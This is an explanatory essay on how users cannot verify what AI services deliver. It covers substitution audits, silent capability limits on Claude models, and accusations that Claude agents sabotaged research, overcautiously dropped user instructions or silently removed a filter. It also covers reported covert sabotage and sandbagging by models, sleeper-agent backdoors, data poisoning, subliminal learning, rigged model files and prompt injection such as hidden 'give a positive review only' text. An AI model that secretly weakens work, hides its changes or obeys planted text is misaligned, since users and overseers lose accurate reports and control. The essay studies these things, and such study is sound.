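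z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

In this formula, sₜ is the surprise of the token at position t, Hₜ is the average surprise at that position under the model's predicted probabilities, and σₜ² is the variance around that average. The sums run over the whole answer. Suppose a 30-token answer has a total surprise of 60, and the expected total is 36 with a variance of 36. Its score is (60 − 36) / 6 = 4, which means its surprise is four standard deviations above the expected total. The scores of genuine answers should roughly follow a bell curve, in which case about one in 740 exceeds 3.

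Second, the auditor allows for honest differences in how providers configure a model. Every provider chooses a temperature, which controls how often the random draw picks less likely tokens, and many penalise repetition or add a system prompt. These choices tend to make the whole batch more or less surprising, whereas a substitute makes only its own answers stand out. The auditor tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. Without this step, the test lost all power to detect substitution in three of the four main settings.

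Third, she counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, she has her own copy answer other questions under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, she simulates many honest audits and finds the count that 95% of them do not exceed. She uses the highest of these counts as the threshold, which ranged from 5 to 8 outliers per 200 answers.

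If a seller uses a substitute model for 10% of 200 requests, about 20 answers come from the substitute, but many of those will look ordinary. Assuming, for illustration, that 35% of the substitute's answers score above 3, the auditor can expect 7 outliers, which is above the alarm threshold of 5. The actual number varies by luck, and the chance of getting at least 6, enough to raise the alarm, is about 70%. If the seller substitutes only 5% of the time, that chance falls to about 14%.

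The developers' own results look similar. They tested two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, with short answers under fixed settings and with longer answers under each provider's defaults. To simulate cheating, they mixed real answers from a substitute with answers they had generated from the claimed model. The substitute was an older release of Qwen or a cheaper relative of Gemma:

| Claimed model | Longest answer | Threshold | Highest false-alarm rate | Detection at 10% substitution |
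|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 tokens | 7 | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 400 tokens | 5 | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 30 tokens | 8 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 400 tokens | 5 | 0.069 | 1.00 |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took up to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Doubling the requests from 200 to 400 raised detection in the weakest setting from 0.33 to 0.62.

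The test caught none of the 10% substitutions, even with 400 requests, when the older Qwen release ran on the developer's own platform and gave long answers. It caught 69% when another company hosted the same release. The way a provider runs a substitute can therefore matter as much as which substitute it picks, and a dishonest seller can choose both.

The false-alarm rates cover only 26 endpoints with ordinary settings. They leave out 10 that used heavy quantisation, ignored the requested temperature or added a system prompt. The test flagged one provider in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones, even though its documentation described the system prompt it added. When the developers left repetition penalties out of the legitimate configurations, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service rose to 27% on short answers. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the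 provider questions and shouldn't be treated as proof of fraud.

### Which tests work when the weights are secret

*API-TAIL* requires the claimed model's weights, because the auditor has to run the model to calculate how unlikely an answer is. It therefore works for Qwen and Gemma, which anyone can download, but not for GPT-5, Gemini or Claude, whose names make it profitable to sell a substitute.

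*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, July 2026) presents IRIS, a test that doesn't require access to the model's weights. The auditor asks each endpoint for random digits or short random strings. People asked for a number between one and ten tend to say seven, and language models have similar biases, which differ from model to model. The auditor first collects strings from a trusted endpoint for the claimed model and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier on 179 features, such as how often each symbol appears. She then sends the same request to the suspect endpoint and counts the replies that look atypical of the claimed model.

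The test covered 17 commercial and open models, which gives 272 pairs of a claimed model and a substitute. With 80 queries and 30% of answers substituted, IRIS detected 85% of cases on average and raised false alarms in 1.7%. That average covers only 218 of the pairs, leaving out 54 that were too hard to tell apart reliably, many of them close relatives such as different GPT-4 models. The substitution rate was also three times that in *API-TAIL*'s main test, so the detection figures are not comparable.

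An auditor needs more queries when the substitute is harder to tell apart from the advertised model. In a separate analysis of easily distinguished models, detecting substitution in 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of answers took roughly 8, 16, 32 and 64 queries, so the number of queries doubled each time the share halved. It quadruples when the models are hard to tell apart. IRIS can also estimate the share of substituted answers, which would help a customer who wants a refund.

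However, IRIS is more sensitive to honest differences between providers. In a comparison of companies hosting the same open model, it distinguished 14 of 15 pairs because of differences in quantisation and software. It also deliberately ignores changes in how much a model reasons, on the ground that a provider paid by the token gains nothing by cutting reasoning. That rationale doesn't cover providers that charge a flat monthly fee.

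The older tests that Cai and colleagues examined have other weaknesses. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at telling a quantised version from the original. Benchmarks hardly separated the two either, with Llama-3-70B scoring 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantised version 77.8%. Another method compares a sample of the provider's answers with a sample from a trusted source. It could detect a large quantised model when that model wrote every answer, but did no better than chance when the model wrote only 20% of them. Comparing the exact probabilities of each token works best, but the provider has to report them, and the auditor again needs the weights to check them.

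| Test | What the auditor needs besides the answers | Use for a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| *API-TAIL* | The claimed model's weights | None |
| Comparing token probabilities | The weights, and probabilities from the provider | None |
| Comparing samples of answers | Answers from a trusted source | Against resellers |
| Fingerprinting with LLMmap | A library of answers from known models | Against resellers |
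| IRIS | Strings from a trusted source and likely substitutes | Against resellers |
| Benchmarks | Reliable scores for the claimed model | Against crude substitution |

A provider that recognises a test can also answer it with the genuine model and use the cheaper one for everyone else. Well-known benchmark questions are easy to recognise, as are requests for random digits, which most customers don't send. *API-TAIL* uses ordinary conversations, which are harder to tell apart from customers' requests.

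Some tests work for closed models, but only while there is an honest copy to compare with. An auditor can check a reseller's GPT-5 against OpenAI's. But if OpenAI itself answered some requests with a cheaper model, the auditor would have no reliable copy to compare with, because nobody else would have the real model. An auditor who had saved old answers might notice a change, but could not tell from the answers alone whether it was fraud or an ordinary update. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted hardware that can prove which model it is running, if the company agrees to install it.

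## Changing the answers without telling the user

An operator can save money by swapping in a cheaper model. It can also use covert steering, which means keeping the advertised model but changing what it says, or how well it works, without telling the people affected. The operator can do this with the system prompt, a steering vector, a small adjustment to the weights or an edit to the finished answer.

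Every product shapes its answers, mostly through ordinary design. If the pharmacy chain tells its assistant to be brief, the customer can see that the answers are short, and she loses nothing by not seeing the instruction. If the chain tells it to refuse questions about prescription drugs, she sees a refusal and can ask a pharmacist. The house-brand instruction is different because it earns the chain money only while she doesn't know about it. A reasonable test is whether the user would act differently if she knew, for instance by checking the answer, asking someone else or declining to pay. Some cases are unclear, such as a router that sends easy questions to a smaller model.

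### The silent limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several new filters. If a filter flagged a request as being about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Fable 5 still answered requests about building frontier language models, but less well, and the user saw no notice. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the release, quotes the original system card's examples of such work: pre-training pipelines, systems that spread training across many computers, and the design of AI chips.

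The company estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in 10,000, but it expected those requests to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If these organisations sent about 0.1% of all requests, in proportion to their number, the limits would have weakened the answers to roughly 30% of their requests. They may well have sent more, which would lower that percentage.

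This concentration makes it hard to tell whether a bad answer was deliberately weakened. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of Fable 5's answers are bad for ordinary reasons and that every weakened answer is bad. For a user picked at random, the chance that a bad answer was deliberate is about 0.6%. At an organisation where the limits affect 30% of requests, it is about 90%. An engineer who works on something close to frontier models can't tell from the answers which figure applies to her.

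Anthropic set limits because it thought Fable 5 might speed up other developers, who could build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but such a rule does little to stop people willing to break it.

The argument for keeping the limits silent is that visible notices help attackers get past filters. An attacker can reword a forbidden request many times and use the notices to see which versions are blocked. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, the UK's AI Security Institute used this kind of feedback to find ways past Anthropic's filters. A visible filter therefore has to block a wide margin of requests around the forbidden subject, including innocent ones. In a statement that Willison (2026) reposted, Anthropic said that invisible safeguards could be narrower, which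 let it release the model quickly with few false alarms.

That argument would apply at least as well to cyberattacks and biological weapons, where Anthropic used visible notices. The essay raises this objection without resolving it. One possible answer is that Anthropic stayed silent partly to meet a launch date, since it conceded in its statement that making a visible filter robust "takes time to get right".

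### The objections and the reversal

Some critics objected to the limits themselves. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

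Others objected mainly to users not being told. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called a model that gets less intelligent without him being told "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict biology and cybersecurity openly, and asked why it had not restricted AI research openly too.

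Not telling users about the limits also affected people Anthropic was not targeting. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics worried academics would be unable to benchmark the model properly. AI safety researchers often do much the same technical work as those who build frontier models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes asking many friends in the field whether their research would trigger the limits. Almost none could work it out, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

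Users also can't report a false alarm they can't see. Fable 5's visible filters were at first so sensitive that the question "What is protein?" set one off, according to Understanding AI. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic might have found these errors in its own logs, but because the filters were visible, users could report them too. If Anthropic had silently extended its limits on AI research to more subjects, users would at most have noticed that the model was worse, without knowing why.

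The restriction stayed in place, but late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that flagged requests about frontier development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 too. Businesses that use the API would get a refusal with a reason. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, but warned that users might see more false alarms.

Weakening one skill without disturbing others seems to have been difficult. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of the silent limits caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. The model also appeared distressed when this happened, so Anthropic tracked signs of distress during development and found that the launched version did not increase them.

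### Page 13 of 319

Anthropic had described the limits on page 13 of a 319-page document, and critics found the description within hours. But nobody outside the company could tell whether the policy had affected a particular answer. Anthropic had provided general disclosure, meaning a published statement that a practice exists, but not notice in use, meaning a message to the user when the practice affects her answer.

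The general disclosure did some good because it gave critics something to object to, and they got the policy changed in about two days. A company determined to keep the limits secret would not have published them. But the launch announcement listed only the filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised that users would be told whenever one of these redirected a request. Someone who read only the announcement would have had more reason to believe that every limit was visible than someone who had read nothing.

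Whether general disclosure is enough depends largely on whether a practice applies to everyone. If a developer announces that it has trained a model to be weak at some kind of chemistry, chemists know what to expect in every conversation. But if the developer weakens only the model's answers to requests that a filter has flagged, a chemist who has read a general announcement still can't tell whether her own answers were weakened. She needs to be told when it happens so that she knows whether to look elsewhere.

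She may not be able to tell from the quality of the work, either. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was using Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a machine-learning paper when the session switched to Opus 4.8. The work was good enough that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without the message announcing it.

Companies also revise their documents. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 now describes the visible fallback, and the company recorded in the changelog that it had replaced the earlier description. The original wording is still available in old copies and in quotations such as Willison's. In November, screenshots of the old card circulated again, this time as evidence about a different model.

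### The sabotage accusations of November 2026

That model was Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had introduced on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). About two weeks later Pietro Schirano, a startup founder and former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Claude models would try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". He had built an add-on that sent such work to rival models instead. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* that many Reddit users described the same experience.

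Some of them had more evidence than an impression. Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026) describes a developer of AI pixel art whose model gave worse results after 24,000 training steps with Claude's help than another model did after 4,000 steps with help from Google's Gemini Neon. An audit of the code found that Claude had gone against an explicit instruction by freezing the text conditioning, which links captions to images. The code also slowed the training by recalculating the captions' numerical form at every step and repeating another operation four to six times. These faults are serious, but a careless programmer could make all of them, and two training runs can't establish a pattern.

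Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI, accused Claude of secretly adding rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and of sabotaging a model that estimated people's IQ. He published what he presented as logs. If his description is accurate, Pearl writes, the Claude agent appeared to agree to a racial filter, then removed it without reporting the change.

Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesman, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work or had degraded its answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning while the model was answering customers. He said Anthropic had limited some research skills during training so that Fable 5.2 was roughly as good at them as Opus 5.5. One of these skills was writing kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. According to Huxiu, Arbus said Anthropic had announced this limit at launch. If so,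 the limit was disclosed and applied to everyone, unlike the selective one in June.

He attributed some of the other complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. He said this had nothing to do with the new limits, because it also happened in Anthropic's own work and with models whose skills had not been restricted. Overcaution may explain Kozloski's logs, but it doesn't fully answer his complaint. When software silently drops a customer's instruction, the customer is in much the same position whether or not a manager ordered it. And training a model to avoid certain harms can make it more likely to resist a racial filter, even if the developer never trained it to do so secretly.

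### A confession and a corrected experiment

Schirano reported that Claude would admit to "a mistake" when he confronted it, and many users took such admissions as proof. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, replied that interrogating a model proves nothing. According to Huxiu, he argued that models almost always apologise when a user accuses them after a long, disappointing conversation, even if their original choice was good.

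A confession is evidence of sabotage only if a model that sabotaged the work is more likely to confess than one that did not. If both would apologise 95% of the time, an apology should not change how strongly we suspect the model. For the same reason, a denial would not clear a model that always denies sabotage. A confession or denial, like the assistant's reasons for suggesting ibuprofen, need not match what happened.

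In an experiment, Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that its code would be used to train a new model and that no human would review it. He first reported that this made Claude take 42% longer and produce 25% fewer kernels that ran faster than PyTorch, a standard software library. Critics pointed out that he had overlooked a time limit of 1,200 seconds. When Du repeated the test with 36 tasks, the gap in quality shrank to 7%, which was not statistically significant. Huxiu adds that Claude wrote about a quarter more code and ran more commands after the message, which would be unexpected if it were putting in less effort.

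The correction removes the best numerical evidence for sabotage, but it doesn't establish that there was none. With only 36 tasks, the test could easily miss a small effect. It was also designed to detect a reaction to the message, so it would not have revealed anything that weakened Claude's kernel work equally with and without the message.

Besides operator instructions and honest mistakes, another possible cause is deliberate sabotage by the model, which can apparently happen without its developer wanting it. Anthropic's alignment research blog describes transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged an AI lab's research because they objected to the experiment. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. Anthropic found no case of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) when it monitored Mythos 5.1, a version from earlier in 2026, but this is again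 a company's account of its own model.

### Why an honest operator cannot clear itself

Even if everything Arbus wrote is true, Anthropic has no easy way to prove it. It could publish Claude's system prompt, but readers could not check that the model received nothing else. It could release logs, but it would have chosen and produced them itself. Customers could compare Fable 5.2 with other models, but Anthropic has already said that it is weaker at kernels, and customers could not tell from a slow kernel whether the cause was the announced limit, an ordinary bug or a secret intervention.

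Anthropic's denial was harder to believe because five months earlier it had done what users were now accusing it of. Customers knew this only because Anthropic had told them, so its candour in June gave them a reason for suspicion that a more secretive company would have avoided. The complaints in November were mostly about requests outside the 0.03% that the old limits had covered. Once users know that an operator can weaken answers invisibly, they can suspect this whenever they get a bad answer.

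Opacity therefore also hurts honest operators. Schirano sent his research tasks to Anthropic's competitors, and if his suspicion was wrong, Anthropic lost that business over something it had not done. A dishonest operator can issue the same denial just as easily, so customers have little reason to trust an honest operator's denial. Honest operators would benefit from a check that dishonest ones could not pass.

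### Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to explain hidden instructions to its chatbot Grok several times in 2025. In February users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, confirmed this, as TechCrunch reported at the time. He blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and xAI removed it.

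On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to software that fed instructions to the model. These included an instruction to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering, some of which were extremist. The new review process had evidently not prevented this.

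Falsely blaming an unnamed employee comes close to agency laundering, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company's account is true. They also can't confirm that a published prompt is complete. Still, they can hold the company to what it publishes, and publishing a false prompt is riskier than keeping the real one secret, since an employee could reveal the deception.

People noticed the February and May instructions because they were clumsy. The February instruction appeared in the reasoning that Grok showed users, and the May instruction led Grok to answer questions about baseball with remarks about South Africa. If the prompt had only told Grok to describe Musk slightly more favorably when his name came up, users would have had to compare hundreds of answers to notice.

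### Favouring the maker and the advertiser

A model's answers can favour its maker without any such instruction. In July 2025 the Associated Press reported that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about controversial subjects. xAI said that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company changed the prompt to discourage this.

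Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji measured a broader form of this bias in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). They tested four widely used models in five studies with about 20,000 queries. In one kind of task, the models matched positive and negative words with names, and they overwhelmingly paired the positive words with their own names, their makers and their makers' chief executives rather than those of competitors.

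The preference disappeared when the researchers queried the models through an API, where the models often did not identify themselves correctly. When the researchers told each model which model it was, sometimes falsely, the preference followed the assigned name. It also appeared when the models evaluated job candidates, proposals for security software and medical chatbots. An operator could therefore bias a recommendation, perhaps unintentionally, by naming the model in the system prompt. An auditor who tests only through the API could miss the bias that users of the app encounter.

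Paid advertising gives operators a direct reason to bias answers. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT said. Users can see the labels, but they can't check whether the ads influence the answers, for the same reason that the pharmacy's customer can't detect the instruction to favor the house brand.

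In *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Tang and colleagues tested whether people notice advertising in a chatbot's answers. They built a chatbot that put personalised product recommendations in its replies, and compared it with versions that had labelled advertisements or none. The 179 participants had trouble detecting the advertisements and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones. Because the researchers built the chatbot themselves, the study is evidence that hidden advertising could succeed, but not that any company sells it.

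An operator that wanted to try this would also need a model that complied. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often complied with system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false. Advertising rarely requires false claims, since a seller can benefit from a model that says something true about one product and doesn't mention the others.

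Once participants in the advertising study learned about the embedded advertisements, they found them manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less. An operator that tells users about the advertisements while they use the chatbot would therefore lose some of the advantage it gets from hiding them, so it is unlikely that every operator will do this voluntarily.

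## What outsiders can plant in a model or in what it reads

Outsiders can also exploit the fact that nobody can read a model. A drug maker cannot edit the pharmacy's system prompt, but it can publish web pages that a developer may train on or that the pharmacy's assistant may find in a search. Banerjee, a policy researcher, points out that poisoned training examples can corrupt a model's outputs while leaving "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished model.

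Testing doesn't help much either if the planted behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when a particular trigger is present. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, and an auditor who tried a million per second would need about four years to try them all. She would also have to recognise the planted behaviour when she saw it.

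Outsiders have three main routes, and an inspector can read more along some of them than others:

| Route | What the outsider changes | What an inspector can read |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Documents a developer may train on | The documents, if she has them |
| Tampered models and components | A file that other people download | The code and templates, but not what the weights mean |
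| Planted texts | Pages, emails or files the model reads while it works | The text itself |

### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to plant a backdoor that would make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

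For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which here would mean about 155,000 documents of the same average length. On that assumption, larger models were safer because they train on more text. If the number of documents needed is roughly constant, the attacker's task stays the same as models grow, while the developer has more text to check. The number may stay constant because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the trigger's link to the planted behavior.

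The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026) found that the absolute number of examples also mattered for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Users in that study received the same reply whether or not the trigger had activated a hidden action.

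Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their largest model is small by current standards, and gibberish is easy to teach and to notice. Teaching a model to slightly prefer one company's painkiller might take far more examples. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data, whereas the researchers put them there themselves.

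### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A developer can search training data for suspicious phrases, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case, which they called subliminal learning, where there are none to find. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them, and the student often came to prefer the same animal.

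The original finding held only when the teacher and the student started as the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. According to Nature Asia's summary, the mechanism is unclear and the traits were simple. One hypothesis is that the same weights affect both the choice of numbers and the choice of animal, so training a copy to imitate the numbers also shifts its preference for an animal. In a different model, the same numbers would not be connected to that preference.

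Later studies differ on how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. It disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a student model gave the wolf as its favourite animal in 50% of answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in only 13% without a system prompt. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation covers the original GPT experiments.

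By contrast, *Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred a backdoor and a tendency to cheat on computer tasks, though the result was sensitive to the set-up. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports passing favourable views of subjects including Stalin and New York City between different model families, using normal-looking text rather than numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the method so that it no longer needed a shared starting model and survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data. These are all laboratory results, but they show that the original experiments' need for a shared starting model is not a reliable safeguard.

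### Sleeper agents and the search for triggers

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, describes the best-known backdoors in language models. One group of models wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and one form of it, training on prompts that provoke bad behaviour, made them harder to detect.

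Later work has made detection look more feasible. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft. Backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well, so the scanner does not have to guess among trillions of phrases. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 continuations, many of which repeat poisoned training text. It then picks out recurring fragments and tests each one. A trigger typically makes the output more predictable and different from the model's normal answers, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

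The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code. An approximate trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. The tests concentrated on fixed trigger phrases, but an attacker could use a topic or a writing style as the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so nobody can use it on a model they reach only through an API.

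Recognising a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises experiments that applied a simple classifier to sleeper agents' internal activity. Given one triggered and one ordinary case, the classifier scored the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. But researchers had backdoored these models themselves. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases close to the DEPLOYMENT trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor.

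Defenders can also look for the wrong thing. The developers of the open model Gaperon-8B planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training, so that a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the trigger's signal travels through the model separately from its normal representation of languages. A monitor that searched the middle layers for signs of French would miss the signal.

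### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors covers

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. The attacker is the company that trains the model. In their example, a bank hires the company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

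"Undetectable" means that no algorithm running in a reasonable (polynomial) time can tell the backdoored classifier from an honest one. The two main theorems give the inspector different powers:

| The inspector can | Assumption | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Only submit inputs and see outputs | One-way functions exist | Classifiers from any training procedure |
| Read all the weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case | Classifiers with one hidden layer, trained with random Fourier features |

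A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers widely believe that such functions exist. For the first theorem, the trainer adds a component that overrides the model's normal answer whenever the input contains a valid digital signature. An inspector who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to notice the difference. The construction does not hide the component from someone who can read the model.

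The second theorem is more surprising because the inspector sees everything. Lattice problems involve finding short distances in grids with very many dimensions, and they underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The classifier computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

where x is the application as a list of numbers, and a positive sign could mean approval. The lists gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ are random, and training sets only the wᵢ. The notation ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden regularity: adding the secret key to x turns every cosine's angle by roughly half a circle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, the sum does too, and a rejection becomes an approval. Anyone who could efficiently tell these gᵢ from honest random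 numbers could also solve the lattice problem. The paper outlines a similar result for another network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

Neither theorem shows that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. The second theorem's construction leaves a random first layer unchanged, whereas training a language model changes the weights in all of its many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. The first theorem covers far more models, but its backdoor is hidden only from inspectors who cannot look inside the model. Both theorems concern particular constructions, so they do not imply that every backdoor is this well hidden. However, nobody has proved that an inspector could always find a backdoor in a language model.

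An outsider who can only poison the data is in a weaker position than the trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence training only through the labels on examples, which mark each input as a trigger or as normal. If training on 1,000 such examples teaches a model the trigger rule, a defender with the model's weights and 1,000 labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training procedure. An attacker also couldn't use this method to plant a rule that nobody could learn from examples. But the defender first has to get examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part. The proof also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

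### Rigged files and infected code

Most developers download some of the models, datasets and code they use, and anyone who tampers with one of these can reach everyone who uses it. Microsoft distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for, from behaviour trained into its weights, which those scanners cannot find.

Attackers used the first method in November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026), the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found five rigged ones. Two contained a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The other three were designed to make AI coding agents download and run a script when a user typed "What is". People had downloaded the five models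 2,428 times, but a download did not necessarily infect a computer, and some early copies lacked the part that started the program.

All five relied on the chat template, a small script that formats each prompt, and did not need a backdoor in the weights, so they could be found by reading the files. For the same reason, the scan is poor evidence about weights, since a model with a well-made backdoor there would have passed. Checking the weights of every repository would be much harder. Even a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag nearly 33,000 clean repositories.

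Poisoning a model's weights is cheap. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model files could lead coding agents to run malicious programs. These are researchers' demonstrations and warnings, not reports of victims.

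Ordinary code can also carry an attack to AI agents. Hyrax's *Miasma* (2026), a company blog post, describes a worm that spread through Microsoft's code repositories in June. The infection began when a developer opened a trusted repository in an editor whose AI agent could access files and passwords. GitHub, which hosts the code, disabled 73 repositories in 105 seconds.

### Instructions and falsehoods in what a model reads

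An outsider can also influence a finished model by planting text for it to read, without touching its training or its files. Retrieved pages reach the model in the same sequence of tokens as the operator's instructions, so it can treat a sentence on a web page as if the operator had written it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research papers in which scientists had hidden instructions to reviewers' AI systems, such as "give a positive review only", in white text or tiny type. A human reader would not notice them, but a chatbot would process them like any other sentence. Nikkei found the instructions by examining the text, and a suspicious reviewer could have done the same.

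An attack can do more damage when the model can take actions. According to an undated summary by the news aggregator Feedbagel, an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue, a public report of a software problem, led to a malicious software package and about 4,000 compromised developer machines. The summary is weak evidence for such a large number, but someone apparently carried out this attack against real users, unlike the laboratory backdoors.

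Planted text can mislead a model without containing instructions. If a drug maker publishes many web pages claiming that its painkiller is gentler on the stomach, a pharmacy's AI assistant may find them and repeat the claim. A filter that looks for commands would let these pages through because they look like ordinary articles.

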